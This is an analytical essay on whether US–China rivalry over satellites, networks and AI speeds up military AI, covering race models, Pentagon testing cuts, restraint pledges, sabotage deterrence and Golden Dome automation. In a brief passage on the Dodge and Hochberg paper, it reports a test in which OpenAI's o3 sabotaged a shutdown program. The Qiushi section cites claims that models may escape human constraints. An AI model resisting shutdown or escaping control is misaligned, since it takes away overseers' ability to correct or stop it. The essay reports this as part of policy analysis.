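A simple game shows how two governments that would both rather wait can end up deploying. Each has an AI system that needs more testing and must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to field it now or finish the tests. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | China waits | China deploys |
|---|---|---|
| United States waits | 10 each | United States 0, China 8 |
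| United States deploys | United States 8, China 0 | 4 each |

Both sides do best if both wait to deploy. If only one deploys, it gains an advantage, but with an unreliable system, and the side that waited gets its worst outcome. If both deploy, neither gains an edge and both risk accidents.

Suppose Washington believes that China will deploy with probability *p*. Its average payoff is then 10(1 − *p*) from waiting and 8(1 − *p*) + 4*p*, or 8 − 4*p*, from deploying. Waiting is better only if 10 − 10*p* is greater than 8 − 4*p*, which means *p* must be below one third.

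If Washington puts the chance that Beijing will deploy at 40 percent, waiting is worth 6 and deploying 6.4, so it deploys. If Beijing reasons the same way, it deploys too. Fear that the other will deploy is enough to leave each with 4 instead of 10, even though neither wants to get ahead and both calculate correctly.

The threshold depends heavily on a country's payoff from deploying alone. If that payoff rises from 8 to 9, waiting is better only when *p* is below one fifth. If it rises above 10, deploying is better whatever the other side does, so even complete trust would not help. Game theorists call this last case a *prisoner's dilemma*. A government that becomes convinced that "speed wins" raises its own estimate of this payoff, even if the technology has not improved.

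Suppose the lone deployer's payoff is back at 8, but backups and spare satellites raise the payoff for waiting alone from 0 to 3. Waiting is then better as long as *p* is below two thirds. Schneider's precautions would thus make it easier to wait, and a government can take them without trusting its rival.

Critics and advocates of fast deployment therefore disagree mostly about the payoff from deploying alone. If AI would decide a war between the two countries, that payoff may well be above 10, and warnings about the rival's fears will not persuade either government to wait. If a lone deployer would gain only a modest edge from an unreliable system, reassurance could persuade both to wait. The game is also much simpler than reality, where militaries deploy gradually and can change course when they see what the other side has done.

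### More competitors and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, models teams that race to build the first transformative AI and choose how careful to be. Armstrong and his colleagues say the model can also apply to other technology races with a large prize for coming first.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's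 success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows its own capability or any rival's. If a team cuts its safety, *s*, by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster slightly more likely. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*.

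With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams face a 50 percent chance of disaster and five teams face an 80 percent chance. If two teams halve their enmity, the chance falls to zero. A higher µ also lowers the risk, because differences in skill then matter more and a team gains less by neglecting safety.

The surprising result is about information. Take two teams with full enmity and µ = 2:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
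|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% |

A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team takes fewer precautions if a rival is close behind.

There are exceptions. When enmity and µ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. When each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win with more teams in the race.

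In the deployment game, each side's choice depends on whether its rival is about to deploy, and credible news that the rival is waiting makes waiting more attractive. The model by Armstrong and colleagues deals with a different kind of information, how good the competitors are, so it does not show that Washington and Beijing should keep each other in the dark. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

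The percentages are not forecasts for military AI. The model has a single winner, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster, but both militaries will field many systems, and a failure on either side could hurt both. That makes haste more dangerous than in the model. However, most military software could not cause a disaster like the one Armstrong and colleagues describe, and the country that fields it second does not lose everything.

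### Weaker oversight of testing at the Pentagon

The best evidence that haste has affected testing comes from the United States. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an independent office that oversees trials of new weapons in realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests.

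In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, who later issued the January 2026 memorandum, ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's independent test office. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that the cuts were meant to save $300 million a year and to remove functions that affected the Pentagon's ability to deploy its best systems quickly.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its figures below are for authorised civilian posts.

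| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May column adds up to 89 posts, although Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) cites 126 from the same audit. The office therefore had between a third and a half of its old posts in January 2026. Cyber and space recovered best, but the reorganisation also abolished a directorate that covered emerging technologies. Staff told GAO that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming.

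The number of weapons programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing, and others had merged or ended, so the staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. Even so, the office has almost four programmes for each civilian post, up from two or three. It also lost access to test data for about two months when the Pentagon stopped work on a support contract.

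The armed services increasingly get new weapons through a fast-track procedure. By February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 fast-track efforts. Its staff told GAO that the services might use the procedure to avoid some of the tests normally required.

This is good evidence of weaker oversight, but it does not prove that the armed services, which run the tests, are testing less. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the cuts might make the office's second opinions worse without affecting safety. GAO found a greater risk of undocumented faults, but no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with such a fault.

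Outsiders would now find it harder to discover such a case. Sen. Warren's office (2026) published a letter in which members of the armed services committees complain that all the test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026.

GAO's figures cover every kind of weapon, and there is less evidence on AI. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, said in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the Pentagon appeared to allow in four contracts for advanced AI models. However, Federal News Network's *CDAO's Andrew Mapes on accelerating AI adoption departmentwide* (2026) describes Ender's Foundry, the Pentagon's simulation project, as a way to speed up testing also. Better simulations might let fewer people test more, but they would not replace an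 independent office that can tell a programme's managers that their weapon does not work.

The PLA publishes no comparable audit, so the evidence supports the critics' account of the United States but cannot show whether China is also cutting corners.

### The cost of delay

Waiting can also lead to deaths. In November 2025 Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the Pentagon should accept more failed purchases so that troops do not go into battle without equipment they need. A unit under attack from drones would rather have a jammer that works seven times out of ten than wait two years for a better one. A weapon that is still being tested also does little to deter China from attacking Taiwan.

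Critics reply that soldiers bear the risks officials accept when buying a weapon, as they did when M16s malfunctioned in combat in Vietnam.

They also argue that testing need not cause long delays. In December 2025 GAO recommended involving testers when a programme is first planned, testing repeatedly, using digital copies of a system and seeking users' feedback throughout. Faults found early are usually quicker to fix. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the letter from Sen. Warren's office, the Pentagon had addressed none of the recommendations by August 2026.

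Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that leads in AI are too short to justify giving up safeguards. The gap in test scores between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A military that gave up safeguards might therefore lead for a few months but live with the resulting faults for as long as the system is in service. But test scores do not measure how quickly each military can turn a model into something its forces can use, and a lead of a few months could still matter if a war began during it.

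The risk of waiting also depends on what the forces would use in the meantime. A unit with no defence against drones is in danger every day it waits for one. But the United States already has working missile-warning satellites, so testing AI to interpret their signals for another year would leave it no worse protected than it is now, unless China found a way to defeat the existing system.

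## The case for mutual restraint

A country that slows down to test its systems while its rival races ahead bears all the disadvantages of caution. Advocates of mutual restraint therefore look for limits that the United States and China would both accept, but they disagree about what would make either government keep its word. The American strategists David Gompert and Phillip Saunders rely on promises backed by the threat of retaliation, while Chinese diplomats want a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, from AI research and the technology industry, rely on fear of sabotage.

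### Promises backed by retaliation

Gompert, a former senior American intelligence official, and Saunders, who studies the Chinese military at the US National Defense University, argue in *The Paradox of Power* (2011) that a modern country becomes more vulnerable as it grows stronger. Linking its companies and forces through satellites and networks makes it richer and better armed, but also gives it more to lose if someone attacks those systems. The United States was further along this path in 2011, but China was following. The Chinese experts Gompert and Saunders consulted seemed less aware of the danger than the Americans.

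Neither country can simply buy protection, because attack is cheaper than defence. *Sino-American Strategic Restraint in an Age of Vulnerability*, the 2012 summary of the book, begins with nuclear weapons. An American interceptor cost about $3 million more than an intercontinental missile. If the missile carries three warheads and the defender needs two interceptors per warhead, the defender must buy six interceptors, each more expensive than the missile, to stop it.

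Satellites are fragile, easy to track, and much more expensive than the missiles that destroy them. Gompert and Saunders contrast defensive cyber software of five to ten million lines of code with malicious programs that average 170 lines. They add that the US government can take years to buy new defences, while an attacker needs only weeks.

These comparisons are weaker for space and cyberspace than for nuclear weapons. Lines of code are a poor measure of effort because a short program may need months of preparation. Since 2011, large constellations have also made satellites harder to disable.

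Attacks in space and cyberspace also kill few people directly. An invasion or a bombing campaign kills many people on both sides, but disabling satellites or a banking network might kill no one unless the loss of public services led to deaths. Gompert and Saunders fear that leaders will therefore find such an attack easier to order, even though it could devastate an economy.

They see little hope in arms control, by which they mean limits on the weapons themselves. Anti-satellite missiles look much like other missiles, and inspectors could not reliably find every jammer or laser. Cyber weapons are mostly software, which changes quickly, is largely in private hands and often serves defence as well as attack.

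But both countries can retaliate. Even after a surprise attack on its satellites or networks, the victim could still do unacceptable damage to the attacker. If both governments understand this, neither gains by striking first, and each can afford to promise that it won't. Gompert and Saunders propose a package of such promises:

| | Nuclear weapons | Space | Cyberspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | No first use against the other country | No first interference with the other's use of space | No first attack on the other's critical networks |
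| Supporting measures | Openness about doctrine and forces | Notice of launches | Consultation on suspicious activity and on threats from third parties |

The space pledge covers jamming as well as destruction and would apply in both war and peace. All three pledges would also protect allies such as Japan and South Korea.

Gompert and Saunders distinguish mutual restraint from deterrence, which rests only on the threat of retaliation. Mutual restraint keeps that threat and adds promises by both sides and regular contact between senior officials. Gompert and Saunders concede that the promises will hold in a crisis only if both sides still fear retaliation.

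Even if fear is enough to prevent an attack, the promises still help, mainly by making it less likely that a government will attack because it misreads the other's intentions. A missile launch announced in advance is less alarming than an unexplained one. The talks would also oblige political leaders to examine what their own militaries plan to do on the first day of a war. Both benefits require little trust, but they depend on officials continuing to talk when relations are bad.

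### Military networks and civilian networks

The pledge Gompert and Saunders propose covers only *strategic* cyber war, meaning attacks on the networks a whole society needs. It would still allow *tactical* cyber war, in which each military attacks the other's networks during a war. American forces will want to disrupt the systems that guide Chinese missiles to aircraft carriers, and the PLA will want to disrupt American command networks.

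Military and civilian networks are hard to separate because their data often travel over the same equipment. Gompert and Saunders think an attacker could single out the military programs that run on shared equipment, but only with exceptional intelligence, precise targeting and tight control from above. They want civilian leaders to review war plans in advance and approve operations that could spread.

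They see no such dividing line in space, where many satellites serve both soldiers and civilians. They therefore recommend that the United States keep anti-satellite weapons only to deter, and never use them first to gain a battlefield advantage.

The cyber pledge also has a large gap. *The Future of Sino-American Relations*, a short version of the argument by the same pair in The National Interest, limits the pledge to destructive attacks on critical networks and excludes cyber espionage and cybercrime. China's Volt Typhoon operation would not break the pledge until the hackers used their access to cause damage. China could promise not to attack American pipelines while its hackers remained inside the pipelines' networks. American officials could complain through the proposed consultations on suspicious activity, but the pledge would not require China to withdraw.

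### Reasons the promises might fail

Gompert and Saunders acknowledge several obstacles. The most serious is that China's military might lose too much by agreeing to restraint. In 2012 its conventional forces were weaker than America's, and attacking satellites and networks might have been its best chance of avoiding defeat. China already promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so Beijing might accept the same promise from the United States without conceding anything, and then refuse to give up first strikes in space and cyberspace. Gompert and Saunders therefore insist that the two countries agree to restraint in all three areas together.

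A second difficulty is that mutual restraint might make China more willing to start a conventional war over Taiwan, by removing its fear that the war would spread to its satellites and civilian networks. Gompert and Saunders answer that the United States should deter an invasion with stronger conventional forces, because threats to escalate are dangerous and not very believable. Deterring China this way has become more expensive since 2012, as China has built up its own forces.

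U.S. allies might object as well. Like the United States and China, Japan and South Korea depend on satellites and networks, but they may not want China to worry less about escalation. Gompert and Saunders write that, in the worst case, Japan might accommodate China or build its own offensive strategic weapons.

A broken pledge of restraint could also be worse than no pledge. If Washington suspected during a crisis that Beijing was about to break its pledge, it might strike first, and the suspicion would be more alarming because both sides had promised restraint.

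Events since 2012 have partly supported the proposal. Gompert and Saunders predicted that Chinese leaders would become more cautious as they came to depend on networks. Beijing did so when it tightened control over its cyber forces, as Cunningham recounts. China also has far more satellites now, and so more to lose in space. But its leaders kept the option of using cyber and space weapons first.

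### Beijing's draft treaty on weapons in space

In space, China has offered on paper something close to what Gompert and Saunders want. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit but does not explicitly cover conventional weapons, according to a background note on the Space Security Portal. In 2008 China and Russia proposed a treaty to close this gap at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. They submitted a new version in June 2014.

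China and Russia's *Draft Treaty on the Prevention of the Placement of Weapons* (2014) would commit its members not to put weapons in space and not to use or threaten force against one another's satellites. The second promise, like the Gompert–Saunders pledge, limits what countries do. Most of the dispute is about the first, which limits what they may have in orbit.

American officials object that the draft does not restrict ground-based weapons. A member could build, test and store missiles like the one China tested in 2007, as long as it did not fire them at another member's satellites. At the conference in September 2014, the American ambassador Robert Wood presented his government's analysis of the draft and voiced concern about anti-satellite systems (Gandenberger, 2014, *Annual report of the CD adopted at final meeting*). Russia replied by asking critics for specific wording instead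 of general complaints (UN Geneva, 2014). Wood was still calling the text "extremely flawed" when President Trump was planning the Space Force (Shephard Media, *US dismisses 'hypocritical' draft space weapons treaty*).

Space weapons are also hard to define, because a satellite such as China's SJ-21 that can tow away dead satellites can also tow away working ones. Banning every satellite with this ability would stop useful work such as removing debris. A treaty could instead ban only satellites intended as weapons, but inspectors would then have to prove the owners' intent.

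The draft also lacks a system for checking compliance. In slides defending it, Liu Wei argues that the text targets behaviour rather than weapons, and that verification is not indispensable. Liu points out that neither the Outer Space Treaty nor the Biological Weapons Convention depends on verification. The Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward example, because the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Liu's point about behaviour is stronger, because other countries would usually notice if someone smashed a satellite, though they might struggle to prove who had jammed or dazzled one.

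The draft would also suit China better than the United States. It would rule out the orbital interceptors planned for Golden Dome, the American missile-defence programme. The Space Force hopes to demonstrate these interceptors by 2028, according to Deng. China, meanwhile, could keep its ground-based missiles and lasers. This imbalance helps explain why Washington has never accepted the draft, though it does not prove that the offer is insincere, since governments often propose rules that favour them.

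### China's protests over American weapons in orbit

China complained about Golden Dome before the United States acknowledged having any weapons in orbit. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*, Shen (2025) told a United Nations committee that the plan made an arms race in space "a real threat". *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, reports that several countries sped up work on offensive and defensive space systems in 2025, and treats the American programme as the first sign of the trend.

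On 14 September 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons", without identifying them. The next day, China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, urged Washington to stop its military build-up in space, as the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China urges U.S. to stop expanding military build-up in outer space* (2026). Xinhua had warned in an analysis the week before that American weapons in space could create a "security dilemma", according to *China warns US space weapons could fuel arms race* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

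The warning is fair, but it also applies to China, whose ground-based missiles and lasers give American officials the same reason to respond that Beijing now cites.

In October the foreign ministry set out a broader position in "China's position on strengthening outer space governance", which Xinhua published in full as *关于加强外空治理的中国立场* (2026). The document supports negotiating a legal agreement on arms control in space but does not mention the old draft by name. It lists self-restraint among its principles and calls on governments to keep commercial space companies from unlawfully intervening in other countries' wars, a demand that would matter to Starlink's operator.

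Its most practical suggestions are modest. It proposes that governments discuss their space policies, announce necessary launches, and warn one another of possible collisions and falling debris. Gompert and Saunders also recommend launch notices, so the two sides could start with those without first agreeing on what counts as a weapon. Such warnings would prevent some misunderstandings but would not stop either country from preparing to attack satellites.

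### The Qiushi essay on AI

China's leaders have also begun to describe AI as a danger to countries' security. *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age*, released by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs in July 2026, warned that AI was lowering the threshold for cyberattacks and conflicts between countries.

A stronger warning appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), 青原 (2026) writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. 青原 adds that during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress, AI might develop unintended goals and could even threaten human survival.

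The essay also discusses military AI. It warns that command systems are shortening the time people have to decide, and that an algorithm's mistake could make a conflict escalate quickly. American critics of haste make a similar argument. The essay reports that in 2026 criminals used AI in automated attacks on water and power systems in several cities around the world, and that investigators traced the sources to several countries.

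The essay's remedies are much weaker than its warnings. It calls for AI to remain under human control and for a long-term dialogue on autonomous weapons, but proposes no limit on what the PLA may deploy. For now, it recommends building trust through small projects on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It blames unnamed countries' export controls for the lack of trust that blocks cooperation on military AI.

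jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, describes how people have interpreted the essay. Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, considers it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. Others may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. On 27 November the journal's website published Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an extract that repeated the warning about human survival, so the editors evidently did not regret it. The essay makes it harder to claim that nobody in authority in China takes the danger seriously. It is weak evidence that Beijing would accept a costly limit.

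### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue for restraint based on threats. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Their paper is about *superintelligence*, AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task.

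A country that built superintelligence first might dominate all others, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals could not safely wait to find out which, so they would have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every government expects such sabotage, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and his colleagues call this arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

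The threat works only if governments can see what their rivals are doing. The most advanced AI needs enormous data centres, and satellite pictures can show their size, cooling equipment and power supply. But the pictures cannot show whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or training a dangerous model. To learn that, a government needs spies inside the company or access to its networks.

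Once it had found such a project, the rival would first covertly sabotage the AI's training. If that failed, it could openly disrupt a data centre's cooling or electricity with cyberattacks. The last steps would be to strike the building with missiles and threaten other targets, though Hendrycks and his colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. Burying a data centre would protect it from some attacks, but it would take years longer to build and cost much more.

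They also suggest ways to make this arrangement less dangerous. They say governments should explain in advance which projects they would attack and how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside the centres. They also recommend developing better cyberattacks, so that governments don't have to use missiles.

This last recommendation conflicts with the promises that Gompert and Saunders want. To make the threat of sabotage believable, each country would have to maintain secret, prepositioned access to the other's networks, perhaps including its power supply. Officials who discovered this access could not tell whether it was meant to stop one AI project or black out a city. A government hiding a project would also have a new reason to blind its rival's satellites. Sabotage might restrain the race to superintelligence while making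 satellites and networks less secure.

### Critics of deterrence by sabotage

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation object to comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens a country that attacks first, MAIM threatens a preventive strike on a country that has attacked nobody but may be making progress in a laboratory. The victim might well respond to such a strike with war.

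Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would find it hard to judge a rival's progress. A breakthrough might come from a better algorithm, which would require no new buildings that satellites could photograph. The work may also be spread over many laboratories. A government could therefore overlook the decisive project and strike too late, or overreact to an ordinary one and start a needless conflict.

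Governments would also need to agree on when a project becomes dangerous enough to attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for an earlier and clearer line than Hendrycks and his colleagues propose. Hendrycks and his colleagues worry especially about AI that improves itself with little human help, but by then a rival may have little time to notice and act. Companies have since made the line harder to draw. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and the chief AI scientist at Tencent, also Chinese, describes AI that improves itself as "a very plain idea". If several companies openly pursue this as ordinary product development, a government cannot treat every such project as a reason for sabotage.

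Secrecy also weakens the threat. Sabotage that looks like an ordinary technical fault may delay a project without starting a war, but a rival that blames its own engineers will not take it as a warning. An attack obvious enough to serve as a warning is more likely to bring retaliation. Hendrycks and his colleagues can reasonably answer that frightened governments may consider sabotage with or without a published theory, so they should discuss limits in advance. That is a good argument for talks, but it does not show that threats of sabotage would keep the peace.

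### Would China cheat on an AI agreement?

Other American strategists reject any negotiated limits on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a July paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants an agreement because it is behind and intends to cheat. Under a treaty, they argue, the United States would slow down while China caught up, because courts would make American companies comply, but the Communist Party stands above China's courts and could ignore the treaty. They compare the cheating they expect with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of later agreements.

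They also think that inspectors could never verify limits on AI. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same AI model could draft a legal document or help with a cyberattack, and its owner's equipment would look the same either way. They want the United States and its allies to forgo negotiations and deny China advanced chips, the machines that make them, and access to them through foreign data centres. They cite estimates that the West could keep these advantages for five to ten years, and they want it to develop military AI as quickly as possible during that time.

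Their evidence on verification is stronger than their evidence about China's wishes. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. The *Qiushi* essay contains no call for a slowdown either. Officials in each country thus suspect that the other would use a pause to get ahead. This suspicion makes any agreement harder to reach, but it does not suggest that Beijing is eager to trick Washington into one.

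Dodge and Hochberg's alternative has some of the same weaknesses as a treaty. They admit that some chips get past export controls. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips. A Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking to use such chips through cloud services. Export controls, like treaty inspections, will fail if chips are too hard to track, so if chips and factories are few enough for the United States to control, inspectors might be able to count them too.

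Dodge and Hochberg also warn that AI models are starting to resist being switched off. They cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in seven of 100 with one. This warning seems at odds with their advice to put AI into weapons as fast as possible. According to a note at the end of the paper, the AI model Claude largely wrote the part containing the warning and most of the argument about verification, and Dodge and Hochberg edited its work.

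The best reply to those who distrust arms control comes from Gompert and Saunders, who distrust it nearly as much and call the idea of it in cyberspace "absurd". The pledges they propose would limit attacks but let each country own any weapon or AI model. A country would know if it lost its satellites or electricity, and a crisis would usually make the culprit fairly obvious. Enforcement would depend on retaliation, not on Chinese courts, which cannot restrain the Party.

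The same approach could cover AI without inspecting software. Washington and Beijing could promise not to attack each other's satellites or critical networks first, whether a person or a program gave the order. Each government would then be responsible for what its software did, and would have a reason to test it thoroughly. Thorbecke suggests direct channels for American and Chinese companies and researchers to share safety information, which would help both sides find faults.

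But even with these pledges, neither country could tell whether the other's commanders had handed a decision to a machine, because nobody outside the command post could see it. The pledges also would not remove every reason to develop military AI quickly. Both militaries would still want it to find ships and plan campaigns, even if they no longer feared losing their satellites on the first day of a war.

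## Does rivalry in space and cyberspace speed up military AI?

A promise between the United States and China not to interfere with each other's satellites and networks would slow the development of military AI only if fear for those systems is helping to speed it up. Both governments have other reasons to hurry. AI companies keep releasing better models, wars elsewhere show what the technology can do, and commanders want to find ships faster whether or not anyone threatens their satellites.

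### What would count as evidence

One sign that the rivalry speeds up military AI would be an AI programme whose sponsors say they need it because of the rival's space or cyber forces. Such statements are weak evidence, because American officials asking Congress for money and Chinese officers competing for funds both have an incentive to cite the other country.

A change to a timetable soon after the rival acts is better evidence of the rivalry's effect, because changing a deadline costs money and upsets contractors. The change may still have another cause, such as an election or a new commercial product.

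It also matters whether a task is too fast or too large for people, because such a task gives a military a reason to use AI instead of hiring more analysts. But this is evidence about the rivalry only if the rival creates the task. Weather forecasters, who face no military rival, also have more satellite pictures than they can look at.

The question is whether a military AI programme would exist, with the same deadlines, if neither country could attack the other's satellites and networks. Nobody can test this, so the answer is always a matter of degree. It is also easy to overstate the rivalry's effect, because the two countries compete over Taiwan, nuclear weapons and trade as well, and those may be stronger reasons for an AI programme.

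### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025 to protect the whole United States. Its planners want interceptors in orbit that could hit an intercontinental missile during the *boost phase*, while its engines are still burning. After that, the missile can release decoys, which are hard to tell from warheads.

The boost phase is short. Lamb (2026), in *The "Golden Dome"*, calculates the timing for solid-fuel missiles. The last row of the table comes from the American Physical Society (APS, 2025), whose study group modelled a slower liquid-fuel missile from North Korea.

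| Seconds after ignition | What happens |
|---|---|
| 45 | The system could fire at the earliest, even automatically |
| 75 | It could fire after 30 seconds spent judging whether the rocket is an attacking missile |
| 150 | A missile from Russia's nearest base could stop boosting and still reach Seattle |
| 170 | A typical solid-fuel missile burns out |
| 289 | The North Korean liquid-fuel missile burns out |

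An interceptor launched at 75 seconds would have another 75 seconds to reach the missile bound for Seattle. If a commander took 30 more seconds to think, it would have only 45. Assuming the interceptor flies at a steady speed, its range would shrink in proportion to its flight time, and the area it could guard would shrink with the square of that time, to 36 percent of the original. The fleet would then have to be almost three times as large. Lamb estimates that defending the continental United States against a single solid-fuel missile would take 4,000 interceptors, so by this rough calculation the extra 30 seconds would require about 7,000 more.

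Few governments could afford that. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a defence of this kind would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with 60 percent going to interceptors in orbit. *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (SpacePolicyOnline, 2026) reports that CBO's estimate is for 7,800 satellites, enough to engage ten missiles launched almost simultaneously. Lamb's figure for ten missiles is 40,000. The gap probably comes partly from burn times, since the SpacePolicyOnline article describes a boost phase of three to five minutes. General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs the Golden Dome programme, puts its cost at only $185 billion.

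General Guetlein said on 14 September 2026 that control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, meaning that a person approves every shot, and can shift towards "more and more automation" as a threat speeds up (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*). A year earlier, Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, went further and said the system must decide without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). A contractor quoted by Defense One (2025) wanted people to supervise the software instead of approving its shots, which would cut a crew from a dozen to two.

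Automation on this scale does not have to use machine learning. Israel's Home Front Command, which Gopalaswamy and Dant offer as a model, can issue a public warning within seconds of a radar detection because officials wrote and rehearsed the rules in advance. Ordinary software could also match interceptors to missiles. Machine learning would be most useful for telling a launch from a decoy or debris, where a mistake would also matter most.

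Golden Dome's first large tests, in the summer of 2026, concentrated on command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). But Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, found no contract for the rules that would link sensor data to a decision to fire. The Space Force has meanwhile promised 12 companies up to $3.2 billion to build prototype interceptors by 2028.

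Golden Dome's task is therefore clearly too fast for people, but the program is a poor example of a reaction to China's space forces because it is meant to stop nuclear missiles from any country, including Russia and North Korea. If China scrapped all its anti-satellite weapons, the missiles' engines would still burn for just as long, so the interceptors would need just as much automation.

American politics has also had more visible influence on Golden Dome's timetable than Chinese moves have. In December 2025, Guetlein promised some ability to defend the country by the summer of 2028, a few months before the end of Trump's term, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Details Begin to Emerge* reported. In August 2026, he warned that work would stop in October unless Congress found a way to keep funding it, according to Breaking Defense's *If funding falters, ‘there’s no Golden Dome,’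 Guetlein warns* (2026).

### Tracking objects and processing images

There are too many objects in orbit for people to track unaided. American intelligence counts 35,000, which form about 612 million pairs that could in principle collide. Software has to rule out nearly all of these pairs before an analyst looks at the rest. But SpaceX and every other satellite operator need the same calculation, so collision warning would exist without any military rivalry.

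Rivalry does create the task of spotting suspicious behaviour in orbit. In June 2026 a secretive Chinese spaceplane released a small satellite, which looped around another Chinese satellite and headed back, The Straits Times reported. The United States has a similar spaceplane and says little about it. To avoid collisions, an operator only needs to know where such an object will be tomorrow. A military also wants to know what the manoeuvre was practice for, and software that learns how a satellite normally moves can flag such a manoeuvre for an analyst.

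AI image processing has more mixed origins, both military and civilian. According to the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, China is using AI to let satellites choose their own targets and analyse data on board. These satellites do not have to send every picture to the ground and wait for instructions, which saves minutes when the target is a moving warship. Saving minutes also matters in a disaster. Gopalaswamy and Dant describe a glacier collapse in Nepal that satellites from four countries observed, but nobody warned the people below the glacier.

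Wars against other opponents also create demand for faster decisions. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* discusses Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that space and cyber forces opened in February 2026. It describes how software makes a growing share of the decisions about who sees, communicates and moves, within milliseconds and by rules that people wrote months earlier. The United States wanted this speed even though Iran has no space force comparable to China's.

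### Automated defence of networks

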